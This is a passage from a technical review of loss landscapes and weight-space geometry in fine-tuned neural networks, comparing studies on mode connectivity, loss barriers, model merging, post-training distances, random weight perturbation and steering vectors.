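Another difference is that Gueta and colleagues fitted a new output layer to every interpolated body, while Juneja and colleagues interpolated the original output layers along with everything else. Interpolating two output layers that began with different random weights can raise the loss by itself. Suppose each body has adapted to its own output layer and produces nothing useful for the other. If f stands for what a body produces and h for its output layer, the midpoint computes

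½(h₁ + h₂) · ½(f₁ + f₂) = ¼(h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + h₁f₂ + h₂f₁)

If h₁f₁ and h₂f₂ are equal and the last two terms are zero, the result is half the original output. The model's answers stay the same, but it is less confident and its loss is usually higher. A new output layer would restore the confidence.

This cannot fully explain the barriers. The MNLI models within each group also had different starting output layers, yet the lines between them had no barriers. Accuracy also fell on the barriers, which a loss of confidence alone would not cause. On CoLA, one run ended in a separate region even though the output layers seem to have started the same.

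The output layer seems to influence where a run ends up. When Juneja and colleagues trained this layer first, with the body frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole network, the convexity gaps shrank greatly and the clear groups disappeared. Because the first stage is a convex problem, every run starts the second stage from nearly the same place. Gueta and colleagues fitted their new layers only after fine-tuning. Fitting them then cannot change where the bodies end up, but it might hide a ridge in the loss between them.

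An experiment with the public models from Juneja and colleagues could show how much the output layer matters. For each line between two of the 100 BERT models, one would measure the loss with the interpolated output layer and again with a newly fitted one. If the barriers disappeared with the newly fitted layer, the two papers would mostly be using different definitions of a good model. If the barriers remained, the small sample or the base model would be the more likely explanation. Repeating both measurements on RoBERTa would distinguish between those two explanations, but it would take at least 24 runs to have a 95% chance of including a member of a 12% minority. The results should include the worst pairs as well as the average. The batch size should also be the same, since Gueta and colleagues used 256 examples per step and Juneja and colleagues used 32 for QQP and CoLA.

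The evidence for several regions is currently stronger for BERT, because it comes from thousands of individual pairs. Neither paper shows that all RoBERTa runs on a dataset share one region.

### Barriers and internal mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied the link between barriers and shortcuts in image classifiers, using a shortcut they could control. They added a small square to each CIFAR-10 photograph, and the square's position indicated the correct class. Networks trained on these images relied on the square and made little use of the photograph, while networks trained without the square were unaffected by it.

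*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* calls two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. For example, two models are similar if both perform as well as before when the square moves and both fail when the photograph changes. The definition concerns behaviour under controlled changes and does not require looking inside the network.

There was a barrier on the straight line between networks that relied on the square and networks that did not, even after the hidden units were reordered, though a simple curved path could connect them. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must use different mechanisms if no reordering or similar symmetry removes the barrier between them. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer, but regard the MNLI results as support from a different kind of data.

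The conjecture does not imply that connected models share a mechanism. For example, if two linear models fit the data perfectly, any average of their weights also fits it perfectly, even if the two models use different features. Finding no barrier is therefore much weaker evidence that two models are similar than finding one is that they differ.

Lubana and colleagues trained a network on images of which 60% had the square, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network was 75.7% accurate on clean images but only 23.6% accurate when the square appeared in random positions, because it still used the square as a shortcut. They then tried a method that deliberately creates a barrier between the new network and the old one, while making the network represent images with and without the square in similar ways. Accuracy on clean images was about the same,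 at 74.1%, but accuracy with randomly placed squares rose to 73.4%.

### Newer generative models

Runs also separate in models that generate text, as most current language models do, and not only in older classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a generative model with about a billion weights, on GSM8K. Larger and earlier changes to the weights again led to higher barriers, and longer pretraining could again make the runs less stable.

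Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, found the opposite pattern in a more restricted setting. They froze 18 generative models and trained only one vector per layer, which was added to the hidden values for every input. They trained each set of vectors to produce a behaviour, such as answering in French or in bullet points. They then tested five points on the line between two sets trained for the same behaviour with different seeds. On 369 such lines, the worst point between the ends typically kept all of the improvement from training, even though some pairs pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine as low as 0.13 for one model. On lines towards random vectors of the same length, the behaviour disappeared.

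Gröger and colleagues conclude that the solutions for one behaviour form a single connected region. But their runs could adjust only about 40,000 numbers in a model of 1.5 billion weights, so they searched a very small part of weight space and had fewer ways to diverge. The result is also a median, which would not reveal whether the behaviour was lost along a minority of the lines between runs. The test measured only whether the model showed the behaviour, so it could not detect whether two runs had learned it in different ways.

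### Equal loss and unequal behaviour

Even models in the same region can behave very differently on unusual inputs. Within the larger MNLI group, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 percentage points on ordinary examples but 11 points on HANS word overlap. Membership in this group and a typical score on ordinary examples therefore poorly predict a model's accuracy on the harder HANS pairs.

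Models along a low-loss path can differ in the same way. Juneja and colleagues connected an MNLI model that relied heavily on word overlap to one that relied on it less, using a curved path on which the ordinary loss stayed almost constant. The loss on HANS rose to a peak along this path. On straight lines between two models that both relied heavily on word overlap, the HANS loss fell in the middle, though accuracy did not always improve.

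Ordinary test sets contain few of the cases on which such models disagree, so those cases barely affect the average loss. Similarly, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that language models pretrained with different seeds come to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. A low loss throughout a region therefore shows that its models can all handle the kind of examples in the test set. Separate tests are needed to show whether they can all handle reversed sentences or misleading cues, and an averaged model has to be tested itself even if both of the models it was made from passed.

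## The shared starting point and the distance travelled from it

Barriers are normal between networks trained from scratch, but uncommon enough between models fine-tuned from one base model that two careful studies disagree about them. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the two cases directly. They took image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned them on photographs, clip art, quick sketches or chest X-rays. They also trained the same networks on each dataset from random weights.

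There was generally no barrier along the lines plotted between two fine-tuned models, whether the images were photographs, sketches or X-rays, and some models in the middle were slightly better than both ends. There was a clear barrier between two models trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. Two such runs begin with their hidden units in the same order, so this is not enough to prevent a barrier. The runs also have to share some training, as Frankle and colleagues found when they copied networks partway through a run.

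The fine-tuned models were closer together as well:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned model to base model | Between two fine-tuned models | Between two models trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 165 | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 157 | 178 | 822 |
| Sketches | 195 | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 200 | 255 |

Distance alone does not explain the barriers. The X-ray models trained from scratch were 255 apart, not much more than the 219 between the fine-tuned sketch models, but only the X-ray pair had a barrier.

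The distances also show how much two fine-tuning runs have in common. If two task vectors have the same length a and their ends are a distance d apart, then

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = 1 − d²/(2a²)

This gives cosines of 0.31 for photographs, 0.36 for clip art, 0.37 for sketches and 0.64 for X-rays. If each task vector is a shared part plus independent noise, the cosine is the fraction of its squared length that comes from the shared part, so roughly a third to two thirds of the change would be common to both runs.

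Baumann and colleagues give two reasons why fine-tuned language models should stay connected. First, long pretraining leaves a model at a point where the noise of further training no longer sends runs in very different directions. Second, large networks have more weights than they need, which also seems to favour straight connections. They do not treat either reason as a guarantee. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes raised the barriers between BERT models, which is a reason to be cautious about the first.

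### One task, two starting points

If fine-tuned models stay near their base model, a task's location in weight space must depend on the base model. Gueta and colleagues tested this with two versions of RoBERTa-base, the original and one that other researchers had pretrained separately. They fine-tuned both on the same datasets and clustered the resulting models by their weights. The models clustered by base model, regardless of the data used to fine-tune them.

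This result is almost unavoidable. Suppose the weights of each base model have length 100, the two base models are at right angles to each other, and fine-tuning adds a change of length 2. Two models with the same base but different tasks would then have a cosine of about 0.9996, and two with the same task but different bases would have a cosine near zero. Subtracting each model's own base first would remove this effect, but the paper does not say whether the researchers did so. It also gives no score for the grouping. Even after the subtraction, a given coordinate may not play the same role in both networks, so task vectors for the same dataset from different bases would probably not resemble each other.

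The two sets of models performed about equally well, which is the more informative finding. Gueta and colleagues conclude that an ability has many regions, and that fine-tuning from each starting point can reach its own set. The permutation symmetry of hidden units already implied many regions, since reordering a good model's hidden units produces an equally good model elsewhere in weight space. The experiment also shows that ordinary pretraining does lead to different places. "The MNLI region" therefore refers to a location only once the base model is specified.

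### How far post-training moves a model

Most public language models come in a base version and a version with post-training, usually labelled "instruct" or "chat". Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared the two versions of eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The comparison runs block by block, where a block is one of the 16 to 36 similar layers that make up the model. For each weight matrix W in a block, Wang computed

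cosine = ⟨W(base), W(variant)⟩ / (‖W(base)‖ ‖W(variant)‖)

relative change = ‖W(base) − W(variant)‖ / ‖W(base)‖

and averaged each over the matrices in the block. The cosine was at least 0.99 in every block of all eight models. The average relative change ranged from 0.006 for Mistral-7B to 0.156 for Llama-3.2-1B.

These cosines are not comparable with those in Gueta and colleagues' clustering test, because Wang did not subtract the base model. If a change is at right angles to the original weights, the cosine between the original and changed weights is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε is the length of the change divided by the length of the original weights. Any such change with ε below about 14% gives a cosine above 0.99, whatever its direction or effect. The high cosines therefore show only that post-training moved the models a short way.

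The high cosines do show that post-training left the hidden units in place. To check this, Wang randomly reordered 8,960 hidden units in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B and adjusted the surrounding weights to match. The block's output stayed the same apart from rounding, but the cosine between its weights and those of the instruct version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Reordering the attention heads, the parts of a block that relate words to one another, lowered the cosine of the attention weights in three models from above 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15. If post-training had shuffled the units, the cosines would not have been high, even if the models behaved the same.

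Four other Qwen2.5 models, which had gone through continued pretraining on code or mathematics, had cosines of only 0.53 to 0.75 with their base models. The paper lists a relative change of 0.83 for the 7-billion-weight code model and 0.31 to 0.47 for the other three, but these figures probably come from different formulas. A matrix that changes by less than half its length keeps a cosine of at least 0.87 with the original, so changes of 0.47 are hardly compatible with an average cosine of 0.53. Elsewhere, Wang uses a symmetric version of the ratio that seems to divide by the sum of the two lengths, which gives about half the value. If the three smaller figures were calculated that way, all four models changed by 0.6 to 0.9 of their original length.

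The distance depends only partly on the kind of training. The chat version of the first Gemma model with 2 billion weights differs from its base by 0.61, compared with 0.049 for its successor. For Mistral-7B, the figure fell from 0.140 in version 0.1 to 0.006 in version 0.3. Ordinary post-training can evidently move a model well outside the range Wang found in newer releases.

### Loss between a base model and its variants

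Wang also interpolated between some of these models and measured the loss on text from Wikipedia. Wang interpolated either all blocks together or one block at a time, leaving the others as they were in the variant. The loss is cross-entropy in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One extra nat means that the probability a model gives to the correct next word, or piece of a word, is on average 2.7 times lower.

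| Variant | Cosine with base | Largest rise, one block (nats) | Largest rise, all blocks (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | above 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | above 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | above 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | about 1.00 (one block) | 0.006 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.990 to 0.995 | 2.76 | 2.68 |
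| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.70 | 9.09 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.53 | 6.52 | 7.75 |

For the first four models, the loss fell steadily along the path from the variant to the base, which was 0.04 to 0.09 nats better at predicting Wikipedia, as expected, since base models train on general text. But post-training teaches models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a model can lose both abilities without becoming worse at predicting Wikipedia. The flat paths therefore show that general language ability survives along the line. Testing for an instruction-following region would require scoring the interpolated models on instructions.

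The large rises in the other three rows are harder to interpret. Wang subtracts the variant's loss rather than the average of the losses at the two ends, so a base model with a higher loss would produce a "barrier" even if the loss climbed evenly. This seems to have happened with Llama-3.2-1B, where the loss rose from 3.22 nats at the variant (a perplexity of 25) to 5.91 at the base (a perplexity of 369). An intact base model should not be so much worse than its instruct version at the task it was pretrained for.

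The likely reason is that the end of the line was not the base model. Wang describes interpolating the blocks, but a model also has embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers before the first block, and a final normalisation and output layer after the last one. If those stayed at the variant's values, the "base" end combined the base model's blocks with the variant's input and output layers, so parts that had adapted to each other in training would no longer match. The location of the rise fits this explanation. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was 0.15 nats for the first block and 2.76 for the last, with little or no rise for the blocks in between. In both continued-pretraining models, the first block caused the largest rise.

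In the code model, 27 of the 28 blocks each raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats when interpolated alone, which mismatched input and output layers would not fully explain. Continued pretraining on that scale probably takes a model out of the region around its base. The size of the barrier, and whether Llama-3.2-1B Instruct has one at all, will remain uncertain until someone interpolates every weight and compares the result with both endpoints.

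### Connecting separately trained transformers

Two separately pretrained models might still occupy the same region once differences in coordinates are removed. Transformers, which all these language models use, allow more such differences than plain networks. Besides reordering units and attention heads, one can rotate the hidden values passed between blocks if every block's weights are rotated to match. Each head also scores how relevant one word is to another using the product of two matrices, W_Q and W_K. Replacing them with W_Q·M and W_K·M⁻ᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, gives the same scores, much as many pairs of B and A give the same LoRA update.

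Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the rotations and other transformations that most reduce the loss along the line between two models' weights. They first matched the weights, then repeatedly built an interpolated model at a random point on the line, measured its loss on Wikipedia text and adjusted the transformations of both models. These transformations change the interpolated models without changing how either original model behaves.

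They tested public pairs of models with the same architecture. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection without duplicates. The models in the 1.8-billion-weight pair were trained on two different collections. The table gives barriers in nats, calculated with Frankle's formula. The last column applies it only from 10% to 90% of the way between the two models, using the perplexities that Li and Shen report.

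| Pair | Before alignment | After alignment | After alignment, middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 1.8-billion-weight pair | 7.50 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 1.65 |

The last column is larger because models near the ends did better than the ends themselves. For Pythia-6.9B, perplexity was about 13 at both ends, 9.7 a tenth of the way along and 15.7 in the middle. Alignment trains on the interpolated models' loss on Wikipedia articles, so it can adapt those models to Wikipedia but not the original ones. This adaptation may also account for some of the reduction in the middle, in which case the small barriers in the third column overstate how well the models connect.

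Tests on other tasks support this reading. Pythia-1B correctly answered 83.9% of the questions in SciQ, a science test. An interpolated model scored 35.5% without alignment and 64.4% with it. On ARC-Easy, where guessing would score about 25%, Pythia-1B scored 56.7%, and the interpolated model scored 29.1% without alignment and 37.2% with it. Alignment recovered some of the accuracy lost through interpolation, but the aligned models still did much worse than the originals.

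In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) had less success. They replaced part of a trained network with random weights, retrained only that part several times, aligned the resulting models and looked for barriers between them. The models were reliably connected when just the first attention layer had been replaced, but when the entire network had been replaced, they connected only on small datasets. On ImageNet and three large text collections, including one of a billion words, barriers remained for every order of heads they tried.

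The two studies are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Tran and colleagues align models by making their weights as similar as possible, without using any data. When Li and Shen used weight matching alone, the barrier for Pythia-160M fell only from 6.28 to 6.04, and for Pythia-1B it rose slightly. Their large reductions came from training on the loss along the line. Tran and colleagues point out that a better alignment may exist even when one fails, because no method guarantees finding the best match.

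They also proved that rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order, leaves fewer ways to align two models. It limits the free numbers in each head's matrix M to the number of dimensions in the head, so a head with 64 dimensions has 64 free numbers instead of 64 × 64 = 4,096. Alignment is therefore less likely to be able to undo an unlucky difference between two models that use this encoding.

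Fine-tuned models don't need this work because their units stay in place. For this reason, Song and Zheng call a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition for connecting large language models. It is harder to determine how much additional training a pair can go through before the two models are no longer connected.

### Learning rate and training length

A higher learning rate makes each training step larger, and a smaller batch makes its direction less reliable. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, combined both effects in one number,

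S = η / (B(1 − μ))

where η is the learning rate, B the number of examples per step, and μ the momentum, which sets how strongly earlier steps carry over into the next one. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves S unchanged. In experiments with image classifiers, S predicted the benefit of averaging two models much better than either setting did on its own.

Raising the learning rate, which adds noise to training, made averaging more helpful up to a point. Averaging two CIFAR-100 classifiers raised accuracy by a median of 1.2 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.2, compared with 0.2 points at 0.01, although the individual classifiers were about equally accurate. At still higher rates, averaging failed. The squared-distance model predicts this general pattern, since averaging can remove more error when the independent errors are larger, until the classifiers are too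 far apart to lie in the same bowl. But it also predicts that noisier runs produce worse individual classifiers, which did not happen. Zhang and colleagues therefore think that noise leads training to a different part of the landscape, where solutions are easier to combine.

They found the same benefit from higher learning rates in a small language model trained on children's stories. With CLIP, a pretrained model that relates images to text, moderately noisy training gave the best combinations of models for different tasks, but those models combined less well with models trained at a different noise level.

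Noise may also help explain the disagreement about fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models. On two of their three datasets, Juneja and colleagues used batches one-eighth the size of Gueta and colleagues', which would make S eight times as large if the learning rate and momentum were the same. But the formula is for SGD, and researchers usually train language models with a different optimizer, so it may not apply here.

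Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, studied training length with Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. They trained separate LoRA adapters for mathematics, programming, following instructions, several languages and safety. For each adapter, they found the step with the lowest loss on held-out examples, then continued training to five times that many steps. The average barrier between adapters for different subjects grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35.

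Kozodoi and colleagues used Frankle's formula, so part of this barrier may only reflect a difference between the endpoints. They suggest that the adapters stay inside the basin because of their low rank. That is plausible, but they did not train full models for comparison, so the small barriers might also come from the base models or the training data.

Despite the low barriers, a plain average of all five adapters at the end of training was 14 to 23 percentage points less accurate than averages of less trained adapters, and up to 45 points less accurate in single subjects such as mathematics. The average of two models can therefore lose much of what each could do even when the barrier between them is modest.

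### Reinforcement learning

Post-training methods move a model's weights in different directions as well as by different distances. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They multiplied out each adapter's matrices before comparing the updates, so that different pairs of matrices with the same product counted as the same update.

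Ordinary fine-tuning with two random seeds gave updates with a cosine of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, but the loss midway between the two fine-tuned models was only 0.004 higher than at the endpoints. The updates pointed in different directions mostly because the A matrices, which determine what an adapter responds to, started from different random values. The main direction in which the adapters changed the output was nearly the same for both seeds, with a cosine of 0.99. Raising the learning rate tenfold roughly tripled the update's length but also changed its direction (the cosine between the two updates was about 0.55), so a higher learning rate does not simply move the weights farther along the same line.

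The largest change in direction came from reinforcement learning on the model's own answers using GRPO. In this method, the model generates several answers to each problem, an automatic check grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. When the answers instead came from a fixed set written by a larger model, the update had a cosine of about 0.74 with the ordinary fine-tuning update, and the loss changed steadily along the line between them. With the model's own answers, the cosine was 0.025 and the update was about a tenth as long. That training run was shorter and apparently used a lower learning rate, which would explain some of the difference in update length.

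Nikolich and colleagues conclude that this run left the basin of ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not measure the loss on the way. Their own comparison of seeds shows that a right angle between two updates is not evidence of a barrier. The short update also kept GSM8K accuracy at 93.7%, close to the starting model's 94.0%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 87.6%. If either model moved away from a good region, it was more likely the one with ordinary fine-tuning.

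They do report a barrier for DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Along the line to the DPO model, the loss rose from 3.82 through 7.06 to 8.64 at the DPO model itself, so, as with Llama-3.2-1B, the reported barrier is mainly a high loss at one end. The test measured how well a model predicts the final answer immediately after the question, but DPO had taught the model to write a long solution first. When allowed to do so, it solved more than 93% of the GSM8K problems.

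*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left more than 70% of individual weights unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning changed most of them. This is compatible with Wang's finding that post-training changed nearly every weight matrix, because a matrix counts as changed if any of its millions of entries changes. Short, sparse updates are less likely to move a model out of the region around its starting point. Testing whether long reinforcement learning runs stay in that region would require interpolating between the models from two such runs and having each interpolated model write full solutions to the problems.

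## Whether fine-tuning adds knowledge or selects what the base model has

Gröger and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer in French, using the answers to just 80 questions. Eighty answers are too few to teach a model French vocabulary and grammar, so the base models must already have been able to write French, and fine-tuning only trained them to use it. The region of weight space around such a fine-tuned model is therefore where models answer in French, rather than where their French is stored. Fine-tuning on a made-up codebook, by contrast, would have to add the entries to the weights, because the base model could not already contain them.

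Fine-tuning that adds knowledge and fine-tuning that selects what the base model already has would both raise accuracy, and both could produce the clusters and low-loss lines that Gueta and colleagues found. Their measurements therefore don't show whether a region stores an ability or only selects it.

### Improving a model with random changes

If a base model already has an ability, a change that brings it out might be easy to find, even by chance. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and measured how often this improved them. They define the solution density of a task as

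δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the model's score, ε is noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight, and m is the required improvement. If δ is 0.1 for a margin of five points, one random change in ten raises the score by at least five points.

Gan and Isola measured the density for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and it rose with model size for every margin they tried. With a margin of zero, which counts every changed model that does at least as well as the original, it rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target.

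Much of this rise may only show that larger models tolerate noise better. If the noise made no difference and scores varied by chance, about half of the changed models would do at least as well as the original. This noise level is within the flat area that Chen and colleagues found around Qwen2.5-7B, and such areas are wider in larger models. The densities of models that beat the original by a positive margin are better evidence that improved models lie nearby.

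Gan and Isola also asked whether the same random changes help on every task. They ranked 500 changed models on each of seven tasks and calculated

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings for two tasks)

D is 0 if the rankings all agree and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the improved models are specialists that gain on one task and lose on others. But luck alone would also produce unrelated rankings. If gains on one task usually came with losses on the others, the correlations would be negative and D would exceed 1.

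Some of the improvements are real, because they carry over to new questions. Gan and Isola turned the search into a training method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 random changes, scores each changed model on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. They compared it with GRPO, with PPO (an older method of reinforcement learning) and with evolution strategies, which also try random changes but use the scores to improve the weights over many rounds. All the methods had the same computing budget for training. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

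| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | Classifying chemical reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 79.8 | 38.5 |
| Base model with majority vote | 12.8 | 82.5 | 43.2 |
| PPO | 35.3 | 83.1 | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 32.6 | 83.2 | 49.7 |
| Evolution strategies | 55.6 | 85.8 | 52.9 |
| RandOpt | 58.4 | 87.1 | 42.3 |
| Evolution strategies with majority vote | 61.9 | 87.9 | 39.8 |

RandOpt did well on the mathematical tasks, but it needs 50 answers to every question, while PPO, GRPO and plain evolution strategies gave one. Voting helps those methods too. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, voting raised all three from about 70% to about 79%, although RandOpt still reached 85%. RandOpt did not improve GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and barely improved untrained networks, so it depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

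Luck also affects which changed models are selected. Gröger and colleagues repeated the search on 18 models, trying 300 random changes to each. On average, only a fifth of the 20 best changed models still improved on the base model when tested on new GSM8K questions.

Part of RandOpt's gain on GSM8K came from formatting. RandOpt corrected the base model's wrong answer on 12.3% of the questions. On another 19.0%, the base model had already found the right answer but written it in a form that a strict checker rejected. Formatting therefore accounted for about three fifths of the newly accepted answers. These figures imply that the base model scored only about 56% with the strict checker, compared with 79.8% in the table, so formatting probably contributed less to the gains in the table.

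### The same gains without changing the weights

A language model writes by giving every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a score, then choosing the next one on the basis of these scores. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains from random weight changes and then got similar gains by changing only the scores:

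ℓᵢ = ℓ + σεᵢ

Here ℓ is the list of scores, and εᵢ is a list of random numbers that stays the same for every question and every word of the answer. Each variant i is the same frozen model with its own random bias toward some words and against others. They selected and combined these variants in the same way as RandOpt.

OLMo-3-7B-Instruct solved 63.3% of the competition problems in MATH-500 by itself, 80.7% with random weight changes, and 81.3% with random word preferences. A majority vote over several sampled answers, with no selection, reached 77.7%. With equal budgets, random weight changes and random word preferences performed statistically indistinguishably in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Voting alone was less effective for weaker models, where selecting the good variants mattered more.

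A random preference for certain words contains no mathematical knowledge, so the base model must already have been able to solve the additional problems some of the time. The experiment supports the idea that adaptation can select existing abilities. But it weakens the case that the base model is surrounded by specialists in weight space, because the same gains are possible without changing the weights. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out such specialists.

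They also averaged the weights of the randomly changed models. The resulting model scored 62.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the original model. This is expected if the changes are independent, because the average of 50 such changes is only 1/√50, or 14%, as long as a single one, which leaves the averaged model close to the base model. Unlike models fine-tuned on the same data, the randomly changed models seem to share no direction that averaging would preserve, so they do not form the kind of region that Gueta and colleagues describe.

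### One vector for every input

Gröger and colleagues looked for selection inside ordinary fine-tuning. If training only switches on an ability, they reasoned, it should change the model in much the same way for every input. A LoRA adapter adds ΔW·z to the output of a weight matrix, where ΔW = BA and z is the list of hidden values that reaches the matrix. With μ as the average of z over many inputs, this splits into two parts:

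ΔW·z = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and the second varies. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters on 26 benchmarks for each of 18 models, then tested each adapter with only the shared part and with only the varying part. Seventeen of the benchmarks were tasks with labelled answers, such as topic classification and medical exam questions. The other nine were behaviours: four traits, such as answering as a pirate; three transformations, such as copying the input; and two arbitrary maps. The table shows how much of the adapter's improvement over the base model remained in each test.

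| Benchmarks | Shared part only | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| 2 arbitrary maps | 74% | 26% |

The percentages in a row can add up to more than 100 because the shared and varying parts can produce the same gain. On the tasks, either part alone produced most of it. The percentages also depend on how the shared part is estimated and removed. Gröger and colleagues normally took the average μ at the last position of the input and subtracted it at every position. When they estimated separate averages for the last position and the earlier ones and subtracted each at its own positions, 84% of the gain on the tasks remained. When they removed everything the adapter added along the shared direction, 75% remained. With a single average over all positions, the order reversed, with 70% for the shared part alone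 and 93% without it. The adapters therefore contain a shared part that can produce most of the gain, but they do not clearly depend on it.

The adapters moved different inputs in similar directions, but this means little because adapters with random weights did almost the same. The average cosine between the change for one input and the shared change was 0.91 for the trained adapters on the tasks and 0.84 for adapters with random weights.

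Training the shared part directly gives stronger evidence. Gröger and colleagues did this by freezing the model and training one vector per layer, as in their interpolation tests. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the base model. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the LoRA adapter had more than 200 times as many trainable parameters as the vectors. The two methods also tended to fix the same mistakes. Of the questions that one method newly answered correctly, the other typically also answered 82% correctly, compared with 51% expected by chance.

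The vectors are the same for every question, so the frozen model has to compute any difference between its answers to two questions. Accuracy rose most where the model mainly had to learn which labels to use. On DBpedia, where the task is to classify articles by topic, it rose from 51% to 98.5%, but on medical exam questions it rose only from 51% to 54%. Training a few vectors can show a model how to answer, but it evidently adds little medical knowledge.

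Fine-tuning can select an ability only if the base model already has it. Gröger and colleagues tested this by training saved versions of OLMo-2-7B to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA produced 40 to 42 of the writing systems, but its shared part alone produced none, and the directly trained vectors produced only seven or eight. After 105 billion tokens, LoRA produced all 42, its shared part alone produced 37 to 40, and the trained vectors produced 38 to 41. Fine-tuning can therefore reach the same result in different ways, depending on how much the base model has learned.

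Gröger and colleagues also measured the width of the connected region that such vectors form for a given behaviour. At least 90% of the gain typically remained when they scaled a trained vector to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its length, or rotated it by up to 34 degrees. They suggest that random weight changes improve a model when the effect of those changes falls in such a region. In the eight models where a random search found any improvement on the nine behaviours, it succeeded more often for behaviours with wider regions (a correlation of 0.43).

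### What a cipher or a lookup table adds

The two arbitrary maps are the clearest test of storage because the model could not have learned their rules in pretraining. One is a cipher that replaces the first letter of the input according to a fixed key. The other is a lookup table that assigns an unrelated word to each letter, and the model has to answer with the word for the input's first letter. With only its shared part, LoRA kept 84% of its gain on the cipher but 64% on the lookup table, the lowest figure for any benchmark. Without the shared part, it kept 33% on the cipher and 19% on the lookup table.

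A vector that never changes can help a model give different answers to different letters because the later layers process the vector together with the input. Gröger and colleagues found that one trained vector per layer could hold about 200 table entries. With a table of 500 entries, the model got only 115 (23%) right, while even the smallest LoRA adapter got about 95% right.

The main result needs qualifying because a constant vector can store new content. Its success on a task therefore does not prove that the base model already had the ability.

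Gröger and colleagues then tried to separate the table's entries from the ability to look something up. They trained vectors on 24 different tables with the same 50 keys and averaged them, which should largely cancel the entries and leave what the tables have in common. They fixed this average in the model and trained a second set of vectors on the entries of a new table. The model produced a made-up entry 98% of the time with only the average, and ordinary text with only the second set. With both, it almost always returned the right entry, and when they swapped in the second set for another table, it returned that table's entries.

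Gröger and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores the entries, while the base model provides the ability to look them up. The experiment partly guarantees this result because they trained the second set with the average in place, so they had no reason to expect it to work alone. But an average made from 24 other tables retrieved the right entry 77% of the time, which suggests that the lookup is not tied to particular tables.

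They also trained vectors on only eight of the 26 letters in the lookup table. The model then answered correctly for 28% of inputs that began with one of those letters and 0.1% of the rest. With LoRA, the figures were 48% and 0%. For traits, by contrast, training on eight examples gave 59% of the improvement that 80 examples did, measured on unseen instructions.

Averaging also separates the two cases. Gröger and colleagues trained three sets of vectors on separate groups of eight examples, then averaged them. For traits, the average kept 59% of the full improvement, compared with 47% for a single set. For the lookup table, the figures were 7% and 10%. Averaging dilutes the table entries because each run stores different ones, while runs on different examples of a trait produce similar directions.

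### New labels for old knowledge

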